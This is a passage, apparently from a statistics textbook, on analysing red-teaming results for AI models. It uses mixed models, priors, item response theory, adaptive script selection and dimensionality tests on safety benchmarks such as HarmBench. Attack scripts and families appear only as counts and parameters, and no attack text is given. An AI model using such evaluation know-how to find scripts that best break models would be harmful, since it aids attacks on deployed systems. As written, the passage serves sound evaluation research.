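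One remedy is a *weakly informative prior*, which makes extreme coefficients unlikely without ruling out large ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) recommends this and notes that a bell-curve prior is equivalent to a common penalty on large coefficients. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* checked for groups of answers that were all right or all wrong and applied such a penalty when it found them. Random effects help similarly, by pulling the estimate for a family with no successes toward the others. The size of the pull depends on the assumed bell curve, since the data show only that the family's success rate is low.

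### When the prior decides the answer

Bayesian mixed models need a prior for each variance component. The choice of prior would hardly matter with thousands of families, but with ten it can determine whether the analysis finds a difference between A and B.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for these analyses released by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One example in the paper estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does on coding and on reasoning. The prior for the spread between the two areas has a scale of 0.1 log-odds, which makes a spread above 0.2 very unlikely. The model's scores, 47% and 84%, are about 1.8 log-odds apart. The prior barely moved these estimates because they were based on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions.

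With ten scripts per family, the same prior would have much more influence on the result. Near a success rate of 25%, 0.1 log-odds is about two percentage points. The table shows the results for priors of different widths on the spread of the A-minus-B gap, treating the noise within families as known.

| Scale of the prior for the spread | 95% interval for the average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 points | +2 to +18 |
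| 20 points | −4 to +24 |

The narrow prior assumes that the gap is nearly the same in every family, so the difference between A and B appears well established. With the wider prior, the interval is close to the t interval of −5 to +25, so the result is inconclusive. An analyst should choose the prior before seeing the results, publish it and repeat the analysis with a wider one. If the conclusion changes, the benchmark has too few families to settle the question.

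### Checking the computation

Bayesian software usually approximates the answer by taking many random samples in several separate runs, called chains. If the chains disagree, the results are unreliable. A statistic called R̂ compares them and should be very close to 1. Ford and colleagues report values up to 1.02 and at least 400 effective samples for every coefficient. Luettgau and colleagues require at least as many effective samples as each chain draws, which here would be 1,000.

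These checks only show whether the software has solved the model it was given. A model with no interaction term can pass them all and still give an interval that is far too narrow.

Faster approximations can also make intervals too narrow. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used one to fit a Bayesian mixed model and got a narrower interval than clustered standard errors gave. It attributes the difference partly to the mixed model's stronger assumptions and partly to the approximation, which underestimates extreme values in small samples.

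### When the model is worth the trouble

For A and B on 100 scripts, a mixed model adds little. The hand calculation gave the same standard error as the t test on family differences, and a cluster bootstrap would come close. These simpler methods also need fewer assumptions and are easier to check. NIST, the US standards agency, compared mixed models with regression-free methods in *AI 800-3* and got similar estimates of accuracy from both. The mixed models estimated the uncertainty more efficiently when their assumptions were right.

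The mixed model becomes more useful when families differ in size. In the coding and reasoning example, pooling all the questions gives a score of about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gives an overall score halfway between the two areas, at about 66%. Averaging the two scores by hand gives the same result, but this gets harder with many families of very different sizes, because the analyst has to decide how much to trust each family's score.

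A mixed model is also useful when there are several raters. An unusually strict rater affects every response they judge, and the model can estimate this effect along with those of scripts and families. It also needs a term for each response, so that ten ratings of one response don't count as ten attacks. The model can include features of the scripts, such as language or length, and estimate how much of the difference between families they explain.

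Comparing many models makes the interaction between model and attack family easier to estimate. With ten families, two models provide nine independent pieces of information about it, and eight models provide 63. Pooling this information assumes that the interaction is about equally large for every model, which may be wrong if one of them resists nearly every attack.

When nobody has recorded which scripts belong together, a statistical model can estimate the families. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity in meaning while estimating the success rate. On four sets of attacks, its groups agreed well with human judgments of which prompts were similar. But similar prompts don't always have similar outcomes, so grouping scripts by their recorded techniques is a better starting point when those records exist.

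The case for mixed models with very little data is less clear. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested how much estimates changed with the amount of data. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times as sensitive to the amount of data with a cluster bootstrap as with a hierarchical Bayesian model. Some of that stability is the intended effect of partial pooling. But a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong, so stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

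Even a good statistical model doesn't guarantee a good comparison. To show that two AI models are equally safe, an analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between them and check that all of it falls within a margin chosen in advance, such as five points either way. Luettgau and colleagues instead suggest calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but that can happen just because one model has so few results that its interval covers almost everything.

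## Estimating attack difficulty and model resistance with item response theory

A mixed model averages over the strength of individual scripts to compare AI models. *Item response theory*, or IRT, estimates how strong each script is and places scripts and AI models on the same scale. Researchers developed it for educational testing, and admissions exams such as the GRE use it. In red teaming, the AI model takes the place of the student and each script takes the place of a test question, which the model passes by withstanding the attack.

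### One scale for scripts and models

The *two-parameter model* gives the probability that a model withstands a script as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log-odds into a probability.

- **θ** is the model's *resistance*. Attacks succeed less often against a model with a higher θ.
- **b** is the script's *difficulty*, the resistance at which a model has an even chance of withstanding it. A stronger attack has a higher b.
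- **a** is the script's *discrimination*, which describes how sharply it separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it.

The *Rasch model* is the special case in which all scripts have the same discrimination, usually set to 1. The table shows the chance of withstanding three invented scripts.

| Script | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack (b = −1, a = 1) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
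| Strong attack (b = 1, a = 1) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Strong, sharp attack (b = 1, a = 3) | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The two strong attacks have the same difficulty, but the sharp one breaks nearly every model with a resistance of 0 and almost none with a resistance of 2.

Differences on this scale are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model with θ = 2 is not twice as resistant as one with θ = 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, compares the scale to temperature in Celsius, where zero is a convention and 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

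### Why the Rasch model ranks models by their raw scores

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that an attack succeeds are b − θ, where b depends on the script and θ on the model. The two effects are *crossed*, meaning that every script is run against every model. The Rasch model is the earlier logistic mixed model without its family and interaction terms.

Let xᵢ be 1 if a model withstands script i and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood of its results is

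Σ [xᵢ(θ − bᵢ) − log(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))].

The only term in the Rasch log-likelihood that involves both θ and the outcomes is θ·Σxᵢ, the model's resistance times the number of scripts it withstood. Once we know how many scripts the model withstood, knowing which ones doesn't change the estimate of θ. So if every model faces all 100 scripts, ranking them by Rasch resistance gives the same order as ranking them by attack success rate.

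*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of AI agents on 250 computer-security tasks. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. The model was still useful for comparing task difficulty with agent ability. It estimated that 66 tasks (interval 48 to 78) had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that even this agent would be expected to fail each of them more than half the time.

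The Rasch model also lets us compare two models without knowing how difficult any script is. For each script, the odds of success against A divided by the odds against B equal e^(θ_B − θ_A), because the script's difficulty, b, cancels. We can estimate this ratio from the scripts that worked on only one model. Fourteen worked only on A and four only on B, so the estimated ratio is 3.5 and B's resistance is higher by an estimated ln 3.5 = 1.25. The standard error is √(1/14 + 1/4) = 0.57, which gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.4.

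This is essentially McNemar's test in different units, and it again treats the scripts as independent. It also assumes that B's advantage is the same on every script, which is doubtful given the differences between families.

### What changes when discriminations differ

In the two-parameter model, the best estimate of θ makes the weighted score Σaᵢxᵢ equal to its expected value, ΣaᵢPᵢ(θ). Withstanding a script with a discrimination of 3 counts three times as much as withstanding one with a discrimination of 1, so two models that withstand the same number of scripts can get different resistance estimates.

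Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, found two models that each answered 83.3% of the questions correctly on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 under a three-parameter model, which also allows for lucky guesses, because one did better on the harder and more discriminating questions. In a pool of more than 3,000 models, between 23% and 31% moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small change in a ranking that long, and the correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.96 or higher on the two tests in question.

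The weighted ranking may be more stable. Li and colleagues split each of five tests into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande, ranking by ability instead of accuracy raised the agreement from 0.943 to 0.981. On the other four tests, the gain was about 0.01 or less.

For attacks, the more stable ranking from IRT may not reflect how often each model fails. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that ability in IRT is a parameter of a statistical model, not an average performance. An attack success rate is an average. A script that breaks half of all models, regardless of how well they resist other attacks, has almost no discrimination, so the two-parameter model gives it almost no weight. It is still as dangerous as any other script with a 50% success rate. Anyone who wants to know how often a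 model will fail should therefore still report the unweighted rate.

### How much information a script provides

A script provides most information when its outcome is hard to predict. To see why, take the log-likelihood of one outcome, x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P). When θ changes slightly, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of the log-likelihood is

a(x − P).

The variance of this slope is the *Fisher information*. Since x is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, its variance is P(1 − P), and the information is

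I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

For independent scripts the information adds up, and the standard error of θ is approximately 1/√(ΣI). The same three scripts give the following values.

| Script | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Strong attack | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Strong, sharp attack | 0.02 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 0.41 |

The sharp attack provides nine times as much information as the other strong attack at θ = 1. It provides much less at θ = −1, because it breaks nearly every model that weak.

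With 100 scripts of discrimination 1, the standard error of the model's estimated resistance is at least 0.2, and it is that low only if the model has a 50% chance of withstanding each script. If the model withstands each script 95% of the time, the standard error is 0.46, and the 100 scripts give only as much information as 19 scripts with 50% odds.

This standard error treats the difficulties and discriminations as known and ignores any tendency of scripts in the same family to succeed or fail together. For claims about new attack families, it is too small for the same reason as the naive bootstrap's standard error.

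### Fitting the model

Resistance, difficulty and discrimination all have to come from one table of outcomes, with a row for each model and a column for each script. The models in this table are the *calibration panel*. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a standard alternating method:

1. Start with a rough guess at all the parameters, based on the observed results.
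2. Hold the scripts fixed and estimate each model's resistance.
3. Hold the resistances fixed and estimate each script's difficulty and discrimination, which amounts to a logistic regression of its outcomes on θ.
4. Rescale the results, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Rescaling is necessary because the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1 to every resistance and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the panel an average resistance of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A script's difficulty then depends on which models are in the panel. If the analyst adds ten very resistant models and refits, the script's difficulty will fall even though the script is the same. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore warn against reading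 these parameters as intrinsic properties of the items.

Estimating a separate difficulty for every script also exaggerates the differences between models when the panel is small. With only A and B, the estimated gap in resistance would be 2.5, twice the correct figure of 1.25, because each difficulty is fitted to just two outcomes. With N models, the gap is inflated by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), or 25% for five models and 2% for 50. A mixed model largely avoids the problem by treating the difficulties as random effects.

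### Choosing scripts adaptively

Once the scripts have known parameters, a new model doesn't have to face all of them. In *computerized adaptive testing*, software picks each script according to how the model did on the previous ones:

1. Start with a resistance of 0, the panel's average.
2. Calculate how much information each unused script would provide at the current estimate, and send the model the one that provides most.
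3. Judge the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the model has faced a set number of scripts, or until the standard error is small enough.

The update combines the outcomes with a prior for the model's resistance θ, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a prior, a model that withstood its first script would get an infinite resistance estimate. This prior contributes as much information as four scripts that each have a 50% chance of success and a discrimination of 1.

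With the three invented scripts, the software starts with the strong, sharp attack, which provides the most information at θ = 0. If the model withstands it, the estimate rises to about 1.2 and the software runs the other strong attack next. If the attack succeeds, the estimate falls to −0.1 and the software runs the weak attack next. The drop is small because most average models would have failed too.

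The method changes which scripts are selected but not their wording, so it is unrelated to adaptive attacks despite its confusing name.

### How well short tests reproduce full benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, with panels of 29 to 82 models. They first fitted the two-parameter model to the full results. On every benchmark, the ranking by θ correlated with the ranking by raw score at 0.97 or higher, so IRT changed the rankings little when the data were complete.

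They then held out ten models at a time, calibrated the items on the rest, and gave the held-out models a shortened test. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from the short test and the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
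| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | about 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

SimpleSafetyTests is the closest in size to a set of 100 scripts, and on it adaptive testing clearly beat random choice. But a much simpler method did just as well as adaptive testing. It gave every new model the same 20 items, those on which the calibration models were most evenly split between safe and unsafe responses, and reached 0.92 without IRT. Most of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from dropping items that nearly every model passes. Random choice was as good as adaptive choice on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench.

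In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a larger panel of 192 models and eight benchmarks, which they found don't all measure the same kind of safety. They calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, estimating a model's full score from about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than using ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

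The two teams' results for HarmBench are compatible, because they used different panels and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured the error in the score, while Spagliardi and colleagues mainly measured the ranking. Together, the results suggest that adaptive testing is most useful when a tester can run at most a few dozen items.

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the short test can be wrong about which of two similar models is safer. If ten models swap places in neighboring pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, every model is in the wrong place, but the correlation is still 0.94. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the short test is part of the full one, so a judge's mistake on one of the 20 chosen items affects both rankings.

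Even perfect agreement between a short test and the full benchmark would not show how models respond to attacks outside the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that reproducing the benchmark with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. For new attack families, the ten-point gap between A and B had a standard error of 6.5 points with all 100 scripts. A 20-script test that always reproduced the full ranking would still have all of that uncertainty.

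Adaptive selection can also narrow coverage. Software that selects scripts for how well they separate models will tend to favor families like 2 and 3, where A and B differ most, and may never use family 9, where B does worse. Li and colleagues recommend *content balancing*, which requires the selection to cover every subject. For attacks, that would mean drawing scripts from every family.

### What five models can support

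The teams behind these results had dozens or hundreds of models. Someone with 100 private scripts may have results for only five.

Suppose five models have resistances of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a script has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Even if the analyst knew the resistances exactly, the difficulty estimated from the five outcomes would have a standard error of about 1.1. Its 95% interval would run from roughly −2 to 2, the panel's full range of resistances. With 50 models spread over the same range, the standard error would be 0.34, and with 200 it would be 0.17. In simulations with up to 1,000 respondents, Takayama and Shimizu also found that the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents.

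Discriminations are even harder to estimate. If a script breaks every model below some resistance and none above it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as a reason small panels produce unstable results. The script just described has a true discrimination of only 1, but five models would still split this cleanly 57% of the time, and the software would then report an enormous discrimination.

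Much larger panels have the same problem to a lesser degree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models randomly into two halves, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that made extreme values unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

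The priors clearly helped, but these percentages don't measure accuracy. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100%, even though the discriminations would then contain no information about the scripts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, which suggests the priors were not that strong. With five models, though, a prior would largely determine the discriminations.

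Even with about 170 models, separate discriminations may not be worth estimating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the Rasch and two-parameter models on each of eight benchmarks. The two-parameter model did better on all eight by a likelihood-ratio test, but the Rasch model did better on seven by BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. They chose the two-parameter model because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, although some of that variation must be noise. With five models, the Rasch model is the only sensible choice of the two.

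Some researchers have nevertheless fitted complex item response models to small panels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimates two parameters per item from 24 models, but relies on priors and warns that the discrimination estimates are especially fragile. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the results of 12 models, or three outcomes per parameter. As a check, they refitted the parameters on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. But every refit used the same 12 models, so this check can't show whether the estimates would hold for other models.

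*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and even rankings when the panel of models was small or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both would be true of a panel with a few well-defended models and a few undefended ones.

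### Related models and repeated attempts

A panel can also contain fewer independent models than its size suggests. IRT treats the models as independent test-takers, but two versions of one model share training data and often share weaknesses. Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested. If a developer patches one template in all its models, a script that uses it may appear to separate resistant models from vulnerable ones when it only separates that developer's models from the rest. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses IRT as a baseline for judging whether models behave too much alike, and likewise finds that this judgment depends on which models are in the population.

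Running each script 20 times on five models still gives only five independent respondents. As Takayama and Shimizu note, querying a model again may reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add another respondent.

A team with a small panel could reuse parameters estimated from a larger one if its scripts come from a public benchmark and the testing conditions match. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards with the same exam questions. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. Ability estimates tended to be higher on the second. Different judges or numbers of attempts could similarly shift the results of attack scripts.

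Borrowed parameters also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on models released before May 2024 and used them to test later models. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Attack scripts probably go out of date faster than science questions, because developers train their models to resist known attacks. In their blog post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

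### When to calibrate and when to run everything

Calibration makes most sense for a benchmark that testers will use many times. Suppose a team calibrates 100 scripts on 60 models, which takes 6,000 runs, and then gives each new model 20 scripts instead of 100. This saves 80 runs per model, so the team must test 75 new models to make up for the calibration runs. A developer that tests every checkpoint during training could reach that number quickly, but a buyer choosing among five products won't. The team needs fewer calibration runs if someone has already published results for every script. Spagliardi and colleagues took the data for four of their six benchmarks from a public leaderboard.

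The savings from running fewer scripts also depend on the price of each run. For the other two benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 for roughly 370,000 multiple-choice responses. At that rate, skipping 80 scripts saves about two cents. Attacks that produce long responses cost more, but the savings become important mainly when people label the responses or when each script starts an agent that works for hours.

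IRT is also useful when some models haven't faced all the scripts, because raw scores can then be badly misleading. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates security systems and six kinds of attack, from port scans to operations by hostile states. It tests a weak system mostly on easy attacks and a strong one mostly on hard attacks. With its attack parameters, a system with a resistance of 0 would withstand 74% of the three easiest attacks, while one with a resistance of 1 would withstand 52% of the four hardest. The raw scores put the weaker system ahead, and IRT can correct this by accounting for how difficult each attack is.

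The correction needs other systems or shared attacks to connect the easy and hard sets. It also has an advantage in a simulation, where the attacks actually have fixed difficulties. If only a few scripts are missing results, running them is safer than relying on the correction.

IRT adds little besides assumptions when five models have all been tested on the same 100 scripts. The Rasch model gives the ranking the analyst already has, and the data can't support the two-parameter model. Spagliardi and colleagues also advise running the full benchmark when it is small or when the evaluation is a one-off. The analyst can still learn about the scripts by counting how many of the five models each one breaks. Scripts that break all five or none don't help rank these models, but they should stay in the benchmark because they count toward the attack success rate and may distinguish a model tested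 later from these five.

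## Checking that one resistance score fits all the attacks

Item response theory gives each AI model a single resistance score, θ. But a model may withstand role-play well and encoded requests badly, and a single score would not show this weakness. Studies of safety benchmarks have reached different conclusions about whether one score is enough.

### The two assumptions behind a single score

*One dimension* means that models differ in only one respect that affects these outcomes. Scripts can vary in strength, but the more resistant of two models is more likely to withstand any given script.

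*Local independence* means that once we know a model's resistance and the scripts' difficulties, one script's outcome doesn't help predict another's. Two strong scripts may both succeed against most models without violating local independence, because their difficulties already account for those successes.

Attacks from the same family often violate the assumption that one resistance score fits all the attacks. For example, OpenAI had probably patched the AIM template, so the first few failed AIM attacks on GPT-4 would have predicted that the rest would fail too, regardless of how well GPT-4 resisted other attacks.

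Such a family doesn't always require a second score. *Investigating alternative approaches for analyzing item task model data* (2017) describes the psychometrician Paul Rosenbaum's idea of "item bundles", such as several questions about one reading passage. The questions in a bundle may not be locally independent, but this usually doesn't mean that they measure a new fundamental dimension. Similarly, a patch for one template may make the results of attacks that use it dependent without adding a dimension. A general weakness against encoded text is better treated as a dimension because it affects many families.

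Either way, an analyst who ignores the problem will be overconfident. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) warn in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* that violations of local independence can make a test look more reliable than it is.

### A check by hand on models A and B

The invented data seem to need more than one dimension, since B does better than A in most families but worse in family 9. Gaps in percentage points can mislead, though, because they vary between families even if B's advantage in log-odds is constant. For example, the gap has to be small in a family that almost never succeeds.

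The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the models within each family and combines the results into one odds ratio. By this method, attacks have 2.25 times the odds of success against A. The earlier ratio of 3.5 came from comparing the models script by script. The new ratio is lower because averaging over scripts of different strength pulls it toward 1. If the ratio were 2.25 in every family, the expected gap would be about 20 points in family 2, 7 points in family 9 and close to zero in families 8 and 10.

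Those expected gaps have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The earlier estimate of the true spread was 17 points, but its interval of 6 to 36 includes 7, so the data are compatible with a single dimension. A chi-squared test of whether one odds ratio fits every family gives a p-value of about 0.26, and half of the test statistic comes from family 9. With only ten scripts per family, this test can detect only large differences, so it doesn't show that one score is enough either.

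### Adding a family term to item response theory

Psychometricians call a group of linked questions a *testlet*. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*, give the standard account of the models for them. For attack families, a testlet model adds one term to the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ + u − b)).

Here u is the model's extra resistance to one family of attacks, and it is positive if the model resists that family better than its θ predicts. It is a random effect that plays the same role as the model-by-family interaction in a mixed model.

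Suppose a model faces ten families of ten scripts, each script with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success. Under local independence, the estimate of the model's resistance has a standard error of 0.20. If u has a standard deviation of 1, each family's ten scripts estimate θ + u with a variance of about 0.4, and u adds a variance of 1. Averaging the ten families gives a variance of 1.4/10 = 0.14 and a standard error of 0.37. The 100 scripts then estimate resistance about as precisely as 29 locally independent ones would.

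A testlet model keeps one overall score and corrects its error bar. It doesn't help if the families fall into two or three groups that rank the models differently.

### Comparing eigenvalues with random data

A common first check for extra dimensions starts by calculating the correlation between every pair of scripts across all the models, which gives a 100 × 100 table for 100 scripts. The table's *eigenvalues* measure how much of the variation its main patterns explain. They add up to 100, so a first eigenvalue of 40 means the strongest pattern explains 40% of the variation. If there is only one dimension, plus some noise, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others.

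Random data also produce large eigenvalues when there are few models. With five models, at most four eigenvalues can be above zero, so the nonzero ones average at least 25 even if every outcome is a coin flip. *Parallel analysis* therefore simulates many random tables of the same size and counts only the real eigenvalues that exceed nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

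Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this check to results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. They used the HarmBench results, which covered 81 models and 398 items, because nearly every model passes HELM's other three sets of harmful requests. Several eigenvalues after the first exceeded the random cutoff. Stewart and colleagues take this as evidence of more than one dimension, but not as a count of dimensions.

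They are right to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar check on 5,055 items and 134 models, and their check allowed up to 22 dimensions. They note that the method overcounts dimensions when there are far fewer models than items. The random tables are also a weak comparison, because even with one dimension, scripts of similar difficulty tend to correlate more strongly than scripts of very different difficulty, which can create a second pattern. Simulating the tables from a fitted one-dimensional model would be a fairer test.

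### Predicting hidden outcomes

A stronger check is to hide some of the outcomes, fit statistical models with one and several dimensions to the rest, and compare how well they predict the hidden ones. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the outcomes and repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and giving every outcome a 50% chance scores 0.69.

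| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.28–0.29 | 75% |
| Three named types of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven named subjects of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three named types are direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

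The 0.470 probably reflects a failed fit. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but judging by the published fit statistics, it fitted them much worse. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which Stewart and colleagues also emphasize. It still favors three dimensions in all five splits.

Most of the difference seems to come from the copyright requests. After removing them, Stewart and colleagues got a log-loss of 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests. The second dimension improved the predictions in every split, but it raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome only from about 75% to 76%.

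Copyright requests have good reason to behave differently, because whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorized them. A model that never learned the lyrics can pass without refusing anything. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found the same division in 100 other sets of results, all from models with downloadable weights. It estimated dimensions from 16 benchmarks without using information about what each one measured, and found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's direct and contextual requests followed the safety dimension, while its copyright requests leaned toward general reasoning.

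### Correlations left over after fitting

Extra dimensions show up across the whole benchmark, while *Yen's Q3* helps analysts find particular scripts that are too closely linked. They subtract the predicted probability from each outcome, then correlate these differences for each pair of scripts over all the models. Under local independence, the average correlation for 100 scripts should be about −0.01. A clearly positive value for a pair means that the two scripts' outcomes tend to differ from the predictions in the same direction on the same models.

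Christensen and colleagues found that analysts were using various arbitrary cutoffs. A common rule now flags pairs whose correlation is more than 0.2 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* used this rule to find redundant questions about eyesight.

This rule needs many models. One hundred scripts form 4,950 pairs. With 60 models, about 6% of unrelated pairs would exceed the cutoff by chance, or some 300 false alarms. With five models, more than a third would. A better test compares the average over the 450 pairs that share a family with the average over the other 4,500. Shuffling the family labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

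Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, made this kind of comparison for subjects of harm. The average leftover correlation was 0.027 within a subject and 0.004 between subjects. They note that 0.027 is far below 0.2, but 0.2 is a cutoff for single pairs and is too lenient for averages. If every pair in a family of ten scripts had a leftover correlation of 0.19, all the pairs would pass, yet the variance of the family's average would be 2.7 times as large as with independent scripts. At 0.027, the variance would be about a quarter larger than with independent scripts.

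### Scripts that treat developers differently

A script shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, when it succeeds at different rates against two groups of models with the same overall resistance. Suppose two developers' models are equally resistant overall, but one script breaks 10% of the first developer's models and 50% of the second's. The script's success then depends on something other than overall resistance. For example, the first developer may have patched the script's template. A difference in average safety between developers is not DIF.

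Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands of resistance, compared the two developers within each band, and set a strict cutoff to account for testing hundreds of items. Thirteen of the 398 items showed differential item functioning (DIF) when they matched the models on one overall score, but only one did when they matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests.

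This suggests that much of the DIF came from combining different kinds of request in one score. But it doesn't show that the developers' models are otherwise alike. Under a looser cutoff, which about 20 items should exceed by chance, the number of items exceeding it fell from 94 to 50, still well above 20. The 32 models also aren't independent test-takers.

DIF can also reveal a broken script. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that were unusually effective in some languages. The most extreme asked how to hot-wire a car, but its Bengali version asked how to warm one up. Models that answered this harmless question were counted as unsafe.

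### Why the studies disagree

Unlike Stewart and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required for using a single score. On another multilingual set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

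Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two dimensions in eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's resistance on every benchmark separately and looked for common factors in the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the tests measure different things. A ratio of eigenvalues shows whether one dimension dominates, while held-out prediction shows whether adding another dimension improves predictions. Stewart and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.785 between resistance to direct requests and resistance to contextual ones. Without noise, two equally large groups of scripts with that correlation would have an eigenvalue ratio of (1 + 0.785)/(1 − 0.785), or about 8. Even when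 copyright requests are included, the published correlations imply a ratio of about 4. HarmBench could therefore pass the test that Zhang and colleagues used.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks, including one that tests truthfulness and one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on the second of these, with a correlation around −0.7. It would be surprising if one score covered all of this. Their third factor is less certain. It is based on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two scored by string matching, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. A fit to the individual items also left it unclear whether two or three dimensions were better.

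**Number of responses.** Zhang and colleagues simulated data with exactly one dimension. With one response per prompt, the first component explained only 24% of the variance, compared with 73% for ten responses and over 85% for 30. A standard formula for averaging noisy measurements predicts nearly the same pattern. If one response has a reliability of r, the average of K responses has a reliability of

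Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Starting from r = 0.24, this gives 76% for ten responses and 90% for 30. XSafety had one response per prompt and MultiJail had ten, so noise could explain some of the difference between them. Noise can't easily explain the HarmBench result, because it doesn't make three named types of request predict hidden outcomes better than one score.

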